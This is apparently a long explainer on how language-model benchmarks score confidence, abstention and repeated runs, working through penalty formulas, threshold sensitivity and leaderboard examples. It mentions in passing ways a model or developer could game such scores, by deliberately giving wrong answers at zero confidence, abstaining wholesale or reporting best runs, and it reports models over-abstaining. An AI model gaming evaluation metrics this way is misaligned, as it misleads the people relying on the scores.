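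It also helps to show the score of the best constant report, the comparison Jolliffe and Stephenson recommend. For a model with Flash's accuracy, the best constant report is 67% and scores 77.8, 11 points more than Flash did. Pro scored 91.7, which is 0.7 points below the best constant report for its accuracy. If Sonnet got ten right, as its averages suggest, the best constant report would score 86.1, about 2 points below Sonnet's 88.

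This comparison also puts Sonnet ahead of Pro, but by less than 3 points instead of 26. An evaluator can subtract the benchmark without rewarding false confidence, because the model's confidence reports don't affect the benchmark. A model could still improve the difference by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, so the table should also include accuracy. σ is harmless only as long as nobody uses it to rank or select models, because that would bring back the incentive to vary confidence at random.

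## Setting thresholds and testing how much they matter

An evaluator who deducts points for flat confidence has to choose where the deduction starts, how fast it grows and how large it can get. In Oliveira's formula, the threshold σ_T controls both the start and the growth. The formula deducts 20/σ_T points for each point that a model's σ falls below the threshold, which is 2.5 points with a threshold of 8 and 1.7 with a threshold of 12. R_T does the same for the range. The evaluator chooses the caps, 20 points for σ and 10 for the range, separately from the thresholds.

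The thresholds make no difference to the three models that always gave the same number. They matter more for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which has a σ of 11.2 and so loses no points if σ_T is 10 but loses 1.3 points if σ_T is 12.

Evaluators can base a threshold on how people will use the score, on simulations of honest forecasters, or on the results of the models they are ranking.

### Starting from the use of the score

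Exam designers often decide what they want a mark to mean, then choose a scoring rule to match. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which adapts six marking schemes from education to language models, deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n options. With four options, a random guesser gains 1 point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, so guessing earns nothing on average.

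Another of the six schemes has three confidence levels. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points at low, medium or high confidence, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, 4p − 2 or 9p − 6 points. Medium confidence gives the highest expected score when p is between 67% and 80%, and high confidence does when p is above 80%. An evaluator who wanted "high" to mean at least 90% could find the point values that produce that cutoff.

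The same reasoning can justify the company's rule of sending answers with confidence below 80 to a reviewer. If an uncaught error costs five times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 20%. But this reasoning can't be used to set σ_T, because a rule about single answers doesn't determine how far twelve confidence numbers should spread.

### Simulating honest forecasters

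An evaluator can also find out how much an honest model's confidence would vary on the same questions. This requires estimating how likely the model is to get each question right, for example from repeated attempts. The evaluator then simulates models that report exactly those probabilities, calculates σ for each, and sets the threshold low enough that few of them lose points.

The table applies Oliveira's formula to an honest model on twelve questions, with σ_T at 10 and R_T at 50. The true probabilities are evenly spaced between the two limits. These figures and the other calculations below use the published formula but do not come from the paper.

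| True probabilities | σ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 99% | 1.3 | 26.6 |
| 90% to 99% | 3.0 | 22.3 |
| 80% to 99% | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| 70% to 99% | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| 60% to 99% | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% to 99% | 16.1 | 0.2 |

The model in the top row would average 97.1 without penalties but gets 70.5. It loses slightly more than the 26.1 points that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost for its nearly constant confidence, although it is perfectly honest and Gemini reported 100 on all its wrong answers. A fair threshold therefore depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model.

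Chance also affects which questions a model gets. Suppose an evaluator draws twelve questions from a large pool, and an honest model has a 98% chance of answering correctly on four-fifths of the pool and a 40% chance on the rest. In about 7% of tests, the model gets no hard questions, reports 98 every time and loses 30 points. With just one hard question, σ rises to 16.7 and the range to 58, so neither penalty applies.

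Moving the thresholds within the range Oliveira considers would not help this model, because its σ is either zero or well above every threshold in that range. Using twenty questions would help, because only about 1% of those tests would have no hard question. If hard questions made up a tenth of the pool instead of a fifth, the false-positive rate on twelve questions would be 28%.

### Fitting thresholds to the models being ranked

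Oliveira set both thresholds after seeing the eight models' results, and discloses this. Oliveira limits the values to that round and advises against reusing them on other models without deriving them again. For the next round, Oliveira plans to draw the thresholds at random from a short list.

In the published figures, four models had a σ of 1.4 or less, while Opus had 11.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15.1. A threshold anywhere in the gap separates the flat models from those two. But eight models are too few to show that such a gap exists in general, and an evaluator who has seen the scores can, even unintentionally, choose a threshold that makes the result more striking.

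Oliveira also describes setting the thresholds with the sensitivity sweep, which recalculates the scores under several plausible values. The paper then cites the same sweep as evidence that the result is robust. That evidence would be more convincing if the sweep had not also been used to choose the thresholds.

A threshold set from the evaluated models' results can also make one model's score depend on which other models are included. For example, if an evaluator penalizes the quarter of models with the lowest σ, adding several models with very low σ could remove another model's penalty even though its answers haven't changed.

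### Oliveira's sweep

Oliveira's main finding is that Flash scored 88 on the 24-question test and 41 on the twelve factual questions, a gap of 47 points. To test whether the gap depended on the thresholds, Oliveira recalculated it for nine combinations of low, middle and high values. Flash's score on the factual questions ranged from 32 to 58, so the gap ranged from 30 to 56 points. Sonnet's score stayed between 84 and 88.

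Anyone can check these figures, because the paper includes the formula and all of Flash's answers. The paper does not define "low", "middle" and "high" numerically, so the table uses the candidate values for future rounds.

| σ_T | R_T | Flash's published score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 | 58 | 41.3 |
| 8 | 50 | 55 | 41.3 |
| 8 | 52 | 50 | 41.2 |
| 10 | 48 | 46 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 41 | 40.5 |
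| 10 | 52 | 37 | 40.5 |
| 12 | 48 | 41 | 40.1 |
| 12 | 50 | 36 | 40.1 |
| 12 | 52 | 32 | 40.0 |

The recalculated score moves by only 1.3 points. Flash's confidence is so flat that it loses nearly the maximum at every candidate threshold.

Other thresholds could produce some of the published scores, but not all of them. Flash's answers earn 66.6 points before penalties, and the penalties can remove at most 30, so its score cannot fall to the 36 and 32 in the published table. Oliveira's figure of 60 before penalties would make those scores possible, but it doesn't match Flash's answers. It also conflicts with the statement that flat models lost 26 to 30 points, since adding even 26 to Flash's score of 41 gives 67.

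Sonnet's scores don't fit the formula either. Its σ and range are above every candidate threshold, so it should score 88 in every setting. In the published table, it scores 88 with a high σ_T and a low R_T, and 88 with both at the middle value, but 86 with a high σ_T and a middle R_T. The formula adds the two penalties, so if the high σ_T and the middle R_T each don't noticeably lower Sonnet's score, they can't lower it by 2 points together. The table must come from a different formula, different data or a mistake.

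### How much of the gap comes from the penalties

Flash's scores on the two tests are about 47 points apart, and the penalties account for 26 of those points, more than half. Without the penalties, the gap would be about 21 points, not the 28 that Oliveira reports.

The grader also rejected two correct answers. Counting them as right shrinks the gap to 31 points, 26 of which come from the penalties.

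The 47-point gap also has no clear unit, because it compares a correlation on one test with a penalized Brier score on the other. Comparing Flash's ranks, first on one test and last on the other, avoids this problem, but the ranks also depend on the penalties. Without the penalties, Gemma 3 27B would be last on the factual questions.

### What the sweep left fixed

The nine combinations varied only the two thresholds. A more informative sweep would also vary the caps, the shape of the penalty, the questions and the panel of models.

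The next table shows how each model ranks on the factual questions under different caps on the total penalty, with the thresholds at 10 and 50. Oliveira uses a cap of 30, and the smaller caps reduce both penalties in proportion.

| Model | No penalty | Cap 10 | Cap 20 | Cap 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1= | 2= | 3= | 4= |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1= | 2= | 3= | 4= |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
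| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Every model changes place at least once. By contrast, none of the nine candidate pairs of thresholds changes which model is first, second or last. A reader who saw only the threshold sweep could conclude that the ranking was stable, even though it depends mainly on how many points are deducted.

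The shape of the penalty matters most for models near a threshold. An evaluator could deduct the full penalty from every model below the threshold instead of increasing the deduction gradually. If σ_T were 12, Opus would then lose 20 points instead of 1.3 and fall from second place to behind Pro and DeepSeek.

Even one question can have a large effect on a twelve-question test. If Oliveira had left out a question that Flash got wrong, Flash's score would have been 46.7. Without the one question on which Flash reported 95, its confidence would have been completely flat and its score 33.6. These two scores differ by 13 points, ten times the effect of all the candidate thresholds. Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes 100 simulations that built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways. The choice of questions changed models' scores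 and ranks, and sometimes which of two models scored higher.

Varying the panel is useful only if the evaluator rederives the thresholds each time. Oliveira removed Gemma and reports that Flash's gap stayed at 47 points. That gap could not have changed, because it uses only Flash's own scores and the thresholds stayed the same. A real test would leave out each model in turn, choose new thresholds from the other seven by a fixed rule, and score the model left out.

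### Sensitivity analysis in country rankings

Organizations that rank countries have faced these problems for decades. To turn measures such as patents, schooling and internet access into one number, they have to choose how to scale, weight and combine them. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli, who co-wrote it, have also published research on testing such rankings.

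One example in the handbook is an index of technological achievement. With equal weights throughout, South Korea ranks 5th if the index averages its indicators, 16th if it multiplies them together, and 9th if it compares countries pair by pair.

The handbook recommends varying all the uncertain choices at once, because varying one at a time could miss effects that appear only in combination. On each of many runs, a computer randomly picks which indicators to include, how to fill in missing data, and how to scale, weight and combine the results. The evaluator then publishes each country's rank with a range around it.

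The handbook summarizes the change in a whole ranking as the average number of places that countries move. On Oliveira's factual questions, adding the penalties moves the eight models by an average of 2.5 places, nearly as much as the 2.6 places that shuffling them at random would.

The evaluator can then measure how much of the variation in the score each choice causes, which the handbook calls sensitivity analysis. The evaluator holds one choice at a fixed value, averages the score over all the others, and repeats this for each possible value of that choice. The choice's share of the variation is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the score.

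For Flash, suppose the total cap is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20 or 30 points, the two disputed answers are equally likely to be marked both right or both wrong, and the thresholds can be any of the nine candidate pairs. The cap then accounts for about 58% of the variance in Flash's score, how the disputed answers are marked accounts for 42%, and the thresholds account for less than 0.1%. These shares depend on the options allowed, and the thresholds would account for more if their range were much wider.

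Rankings can do poorly in such tests and still be useful. JRC (2017) audited the CRI Index, a country ranking, and found robust ranks for only a third of countries. It still judged the index reliable, and published the ranks with confidence intervals so that readers could see which ones to trust. According to the handbook, robustness also isn't enough to make an index sensible. A spread penalty that measures the wrong thing will do so at every threshold.

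### Preregistration and specification curves

Researchers can reduce the temptation to pick a convenient threshold by preregistering their study, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Oliveira deposited the scoring rules and thresholds after collecting the data, and describes the registration as retroactive.

A specification curve shows the results under many reasonable combinations of choices, sorted from lowest to highest. This method and multiverse analysis, which is closely related, include combinations that the researchers did not prefer, so readers can see whether a finding depends on one particular combination.

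*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied preregistration and specification curves to an AI evaluation. The study tested whether six models give less safe answers when a program wraps them in extra steps. One such program, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately, and combines the answers. Gringras also published a table of nine departures from the registered plan, four of which were later corrected to match the plan.

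The main curve had 18 combinations, from three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating answers that the grading program couldn't read. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. Another program, ReAct, had a much smaller effect that was statistically significant in only 12, so a paper that reported just one combination might or might not have found a significant effect.

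A specification curve can't show the effect of a choice that it doesn't vary, and the 18 combinations did not include different ways of detecting refusals. The registered plan required a language model as judge, but an earlier version of Gringras's paper had used keyword matching instead. A comparison showed that keyword matching would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it gave DeepSeek an apparent drop of 14.2 points, where the judge found a rise of 3.6.

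*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) also found that the scoring method can matter more than other details of a test. The average accuracy that held up across scoring methods was 31%, compared with 40% across prompt formats and 60% across orderings of the answer options.

Evaluators also need to know how much a ranking would change for trivial reasons. *Check The Scoreboard* tested six marking schemes on 31 models and, for comparison, reworded the ordinary prompt without changing the scoring. Four of the schemes, including one based on the Brier score, changed the ranking by clearly more than the rewording could explain. The other two, a penalty for wrong answers and a three-level confidence scheme, changed it much less.

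### When the questions matter more than the formula

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI agents, examined the choices behind its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Correcting a mistake in METR's statistical model had just lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, and METR wanted to know what else might affect the estimates.

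METR's standard estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, was 12 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the results changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Counting all tasks longer than 8 hours as 8 hours lowered the figures for recent models by 10% to 15%, and removing the weights that balance similar tasks changed them by less than 10%.

The selection of tasks had a larger effect. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a group of five tasks on which the model had done unusually well. METR's confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts, often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Most of the alternative formulas gave results within those intervals, and METR concluded that the choice of tasks contributed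 more uncertainty than the analysis did.

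## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

A penalty for wrong answers is easier to justify than a spread penalty, because its size follows from how much worse an error is than no answer. The model only has to decide whether to answer, not state its confidence, so an evaluator can add the penalty to an ordinary benchmark.

### Why guessing wins under ordinary scoring

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better even when p is 1%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves that abstaining never gives the best expected score under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns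 to which answers the grader will accept.

They give an example with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Under instructions never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy when it could abstain doesn't mean that it had less knowledge.

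More knowledgeable models would not remove the problem, because a model has no way to find some answers, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. Even WildBench, the one benchmark in the review that might give some credit for admitting uncertainty, probably rewards guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

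### The penalty that sets a threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. An evaluator who wants models to answer only above a chosen t can solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t).

| Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
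|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The penalty grows quickly because answers with a 90% chance of being correct are right nine times for every error. For such answers to be only just worth giving, one error must cancel nine correct answers.

Evaluators can get the same effect by giving credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t, and a wrong answer earns 0. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns p on average, so it beats abstaining when p is above t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), the scores under the penalty, so the two versions always rank models in the same order. Score differences are smaller under the credit version, however. With a threshold of 90%, a perfect model beats one that always abstains by 1 point per question under the penalty, but by only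 0.1 under the credit.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the general formula. For any three rewards where a right answer earns more than abstaining and a wrong one earns no more than abstaining, the threshold is

(reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) ÷ (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer).

Two schemes with the same threshold rank models identically, so the threshold is the only real choice the evaluator makes.

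A model that judges its chances correctly does best by answering honestly under this rule, as it would under a proper scoring rule. However, its choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above t. The model also has no reason to get a question wrong on purpose, because every wrong answer loses L points.

The rule is much older than language models. Ravikumar traces it to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Schools have long used negative marking for a similar purpose, and UNU's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* cites older versions of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as an example.

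Exam penalties are usually much milder than those for language models. On a question with five options, the deduction described earlier is a quarter of a point, which only cancels the gain from blind guessing. Answering is then worthwhile above 20% confidence, so a student who can rule out one option, and has a 25% chance of being right, should guess. An evaluator who wants a model to abstain unless it is 90% sure needs a penalty 36 times as large.

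### Stating the rule in the prompt

Evaluators have traditionally applied error penalties without telling the model about them. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model then can't know how cautious to be, because the harm an error does depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but overstating how many people an elevator can carry could be dangerous. They propose open rubrics, in which the prompt states how the evaluator will score errors and abstentions. A model can then guess freely when there is no penalty for errors and abstain more readily when the penalty is high.

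To test how this affects developers' incentives, they used a simple way of reducing errors. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models. Each cell in the table gives a model's average score per question without the check, then with it.

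| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at the first column of scores, which is ordinary accuracy, would reject the check. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. But its error rate, which is the difference between its scores at L = 0 and L = 1, fell from 44% to 14%. The check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 right ones, so it raises GPT-5's score at any penalty above about 0.23 points. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most right answers for each error removed, and its break-even penalty is about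 0.53 points, so the check raises all four models' scores at any penalty above that.

The check raised every model's score at L = 1 even when the rule was hidden, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worth using. Stating the rule mainly helped models that did not use the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With the check in place, stating the rule added only 0.02 to 0.05.

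When the prompt states the rule and there is no penalty, the check no longer lowers accuracy. However, the prompt in that condition forbids abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead. These scores therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, but they don't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

### When saying nothing scores best

Kalai and colleagues also stated penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers. At both penalties, no unaided model scored above zero, the score for always abstaining.

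| Model, rule stated, no check | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that judges its chances correctly and follows the rule can't expect to score below zero, because it answers only when the expected gain is positive. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. But a model with reasonable confidence could also score below zero if it failed to compare that confidence with the threshold.

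Always abstaining is a degenerate strategy, but its score is a useful baseline. As Ravikumar points out, a model beats it only if the fraction of its attempted answers that are correct exceeds t. If no model on a leaderboard meets this condition, a model that never answers would rank first, and the order of the others can depend more on how rarely they answer than on what they know.

Ravikumar applies two penalties to older SimpleQA results for eight models, all of which score below zero under both. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, OpenAI's o1-preview leads with −5.4 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 2, it drops to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet leads with −32.9. Claude 3 Sonnet declined three-quarters of the questions and answered 5.7% of all questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for o1-preview.

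A penalty that leaves every model with a score below zero is too high for ranking models on those questions, but it may still be right for a particular use. If a hospital needs answers that are right at least 90% of the time and every model scores below zero at L = 9, none of them meets the hospital's standard unaided.

Testing at several penalties also exposes a model that follows the same policy regardless of the penalty. Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 95% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, a 70% chance on each of another 30 and a 20% chance on each of the last 30. The table gives the expected total score for five policies.

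| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 30 | −40 | −250 |
| Answer the 95% and 70% groups | 59 | 48 | 26 | −40 |
| Answer only the 95% group | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the stated threshold | 65 | 48 | 32 | 20 |

Each of the first three policies is best at one or more penalties, but only the last policy is best at all four. A fixed policy is also easy to recognize because each time L rises by 1, its score falls by the same amount, which equals its number of errors.

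To run this test, evaluators must ask the questions again under each stated rule. Ravikumar recommends an alternative that takes less work: collect one set of answers and publish the scores under many penalties. Readers can then choose the penalty that suits their use, but the scores can't show whether a model would have adjusted to each rule.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with a hidden scoring rule is closer to normal use. They add that such a test, with penalties suited to each situation, could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Open rubrics can't measure this because the prompt already states how serious an error is.

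Open rubrics also depend on models following the rule. In the *Nature* experiment, models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Moon (2026) argues in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that a rise in abstention doesn't by itself show compliance, because a model may be reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold's value.

Moon, an independent researcher, tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training, for a total of 12 versions. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain below a given probability and states the credit for abstaining. On half of the 1,000 trivia questions, Moon also tested the prompts with an added line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of those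 questions on which the models abstained.

| Stated threshold | Rule alone | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. With the rule alone, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the models abstain slightly less, when under the rule they should have abstained more.

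Decisions on single questions were often inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one. With the rule alone, the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Moon notes that some reversals could be noise, and that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence in its answer.

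With the "I abstain" line, decisions were much more consistent, but abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, which left little room for it to rise. A model that follows the rule but greatly underestimates its chance of being right could also produce this pattern. The final OLMo 3 behaved as if its answers to 483 of the 500 questions had less than an even chance of being right, though it got 32% of those questions right when it had to guess.

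The line also improved the models' scores. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 models scored between −1.08 and −0.23 per question with the rule alone. With the line, the average score on half of the questions was about 0.03. The models were right on 84% of the few questions they answered, but most of the improvement came from answering so few. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily mistake the improvement for better judgment.

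Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by showing each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct. The prompt also gave the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. When the prompt left out the question and answer, the average rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. These results suggest that part of the models' trouble was applying the threshold. The evidence is less clear for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, whose decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability.

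Wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a 75% threshold, the model abstained 20% of the time with Kalai and colleagues' wording, 24% when Moon expressed the same rule as a 3-point penalty, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. When the prompt gave no threshold and only allowed the model to say "I don't know", it abstained 55% of the time. The credit and the penalty are mathematically equivalent, but an evaluator can't assume that every wording of them will produce the same behavior.

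Evaluators also have to decide what counts as abstaining. With the original wording, more than a third of the replies that Moon's grading model counted as abstentions did not abstain in the first sentence. A simpler program that checked only the first sentence found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families.

These results may not apply to the strongest models. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in three families the larger model was better at comparing the stated probability with the threshold. But this ability did not carry over to real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test, but with the "I abstain" line its abstention rate was only 3.4 points higher at a threshold of 90% than at 50%.

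A model can score well without following the stated confidence threshold. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at a threshold of 75%, well above the score for always abstaining, but it abstained slightly less often at 90% than at 50%. Larger models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was 10%.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then judges whether its answer is true. A program converts that judgment into a probability, using a conversion calibrated on questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is below t. The program answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Raising the threshold can never make the program answer more questions, but its score still depends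 on how accurate the probabilities are. When Moon calibrated the conversion on one trivia dataset and used it on another, the program's score at the 75% threshold was lower than it would have been if it had always abstained.

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers. Rewording the prompt is another useful check. After Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds, the model answered only 1% of questions at a 75% threshold, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to at least 93%.

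### The Omniscience index

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a public leaderboard that subtracts points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions.

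Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, so a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty or the 50% threshold.

When the index launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although GPT-5 got more questions right (39%, compared with 36%). GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out to a score of about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always abstained would have placed fourth, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

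Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A model that always abstained would now score far below the leaders.

The order of the leading models still depends on the penalty. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 means that it got 22% wrong. Gemini's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Applying other penalties to the same answers gives these approximate scores:

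| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable scores higher than Gemini if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Gemini leads if the penalty is larger. Someone who can easily check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable, but Gemini would be better for someone who can't.

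The leaderboard also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Used alone, this measure rewards models for abstaining. Artificial Analysis earlier listed a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

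The hallucination rate also affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the weights in version 5.0. Omniscience accuracy counts for 10%, and the hallucination rate counts for 5%, scored as the share of responses not marked correct that aren't wrong answers either. A model that always abstained would therefore get a third of the points available for Omniscience.

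Dividing errors by the number of questions a model didn't get right can also cancel the reward for a right answer. Suppose Fable 5.1 replaced one abstention in every 100 questions with a right answer. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the overall index. But its 22 errors would be divided by 31 questions instead of 32, which would raise its hallucination rate from 68.8% to 71.0% and subtract 0.11 points from the index. The Omniscience Index divides by all the questions, so the same change would raise it by 1 point.

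## Penalties for results that change between runs

Language models generate text partly at random, so some answers usually change when an evaluator repeats a test. Some evaluators lower a system's score if its results vary too much between runs. Spread penalties instead apply when confidence varies too little across the questions in one run. A model can incur both penalties if it reports 95% confidence every time while its answers keep changing.

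Developers can exploit run-to-run variance by reporting only their best run. Suppose a system's benchmark scores average 70 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five runs will average about 73.5, and the best of twenty about 75.6, although the system hasn't changed.

Variance also matters to users, who often get only one attempt. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times.

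### Three ways to score repeated runs

A penalized mean is the average score over several runs minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 1.5, a system that averages 80 with a standard deviation of 4 scores 74.

An all-attempts score is the share of tasks that a system completes on every one of k attempts. If a system has a 90% chance of completing each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected score over five attempts is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A system that always completes the same nine-tenths of the tasks and never completes the rest also averages 90% per attempt, but its all-attempts score is 90%. Real systems fall between these two cases. The GPT-5 agent succeeded on 57.6% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed 19% of tasks on all three attempts, but it completed 45%.

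Evaluators often run a task more than k times and calculate how likely a random selection of k of those runs is to contain only successes. This estimate is right on average but very noisy for a single task when k is close to the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. The estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 2.2%, but for an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the chance is 17%. With ten runs and a k of eight, the estimate can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%.

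An all-wordings score counts a question as correct only if the model answers every reworded version correctly. It can reveal problems that exact repeats miss. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models' survey answers with people's. One model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93% of the time but gave contradictory answers to opposing personality items about 21% of the time. More consistency isn't always better in this setting, because the aim is to match people. People gave consistent answers across rewordings about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time.

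### When a better system gets a lower score

A penalized mean can rank a system below one that never outperforms it. Suppose system A always scores 60, while system B scores 60 or 100 with equal chance. B has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20. If the penalty is 1.5 standard deviations, B's penalized score is 80 − 30 = 50, which is 10 points below A's. B's developer could raise that score to 60 by deliberately making B score 60 on every run.

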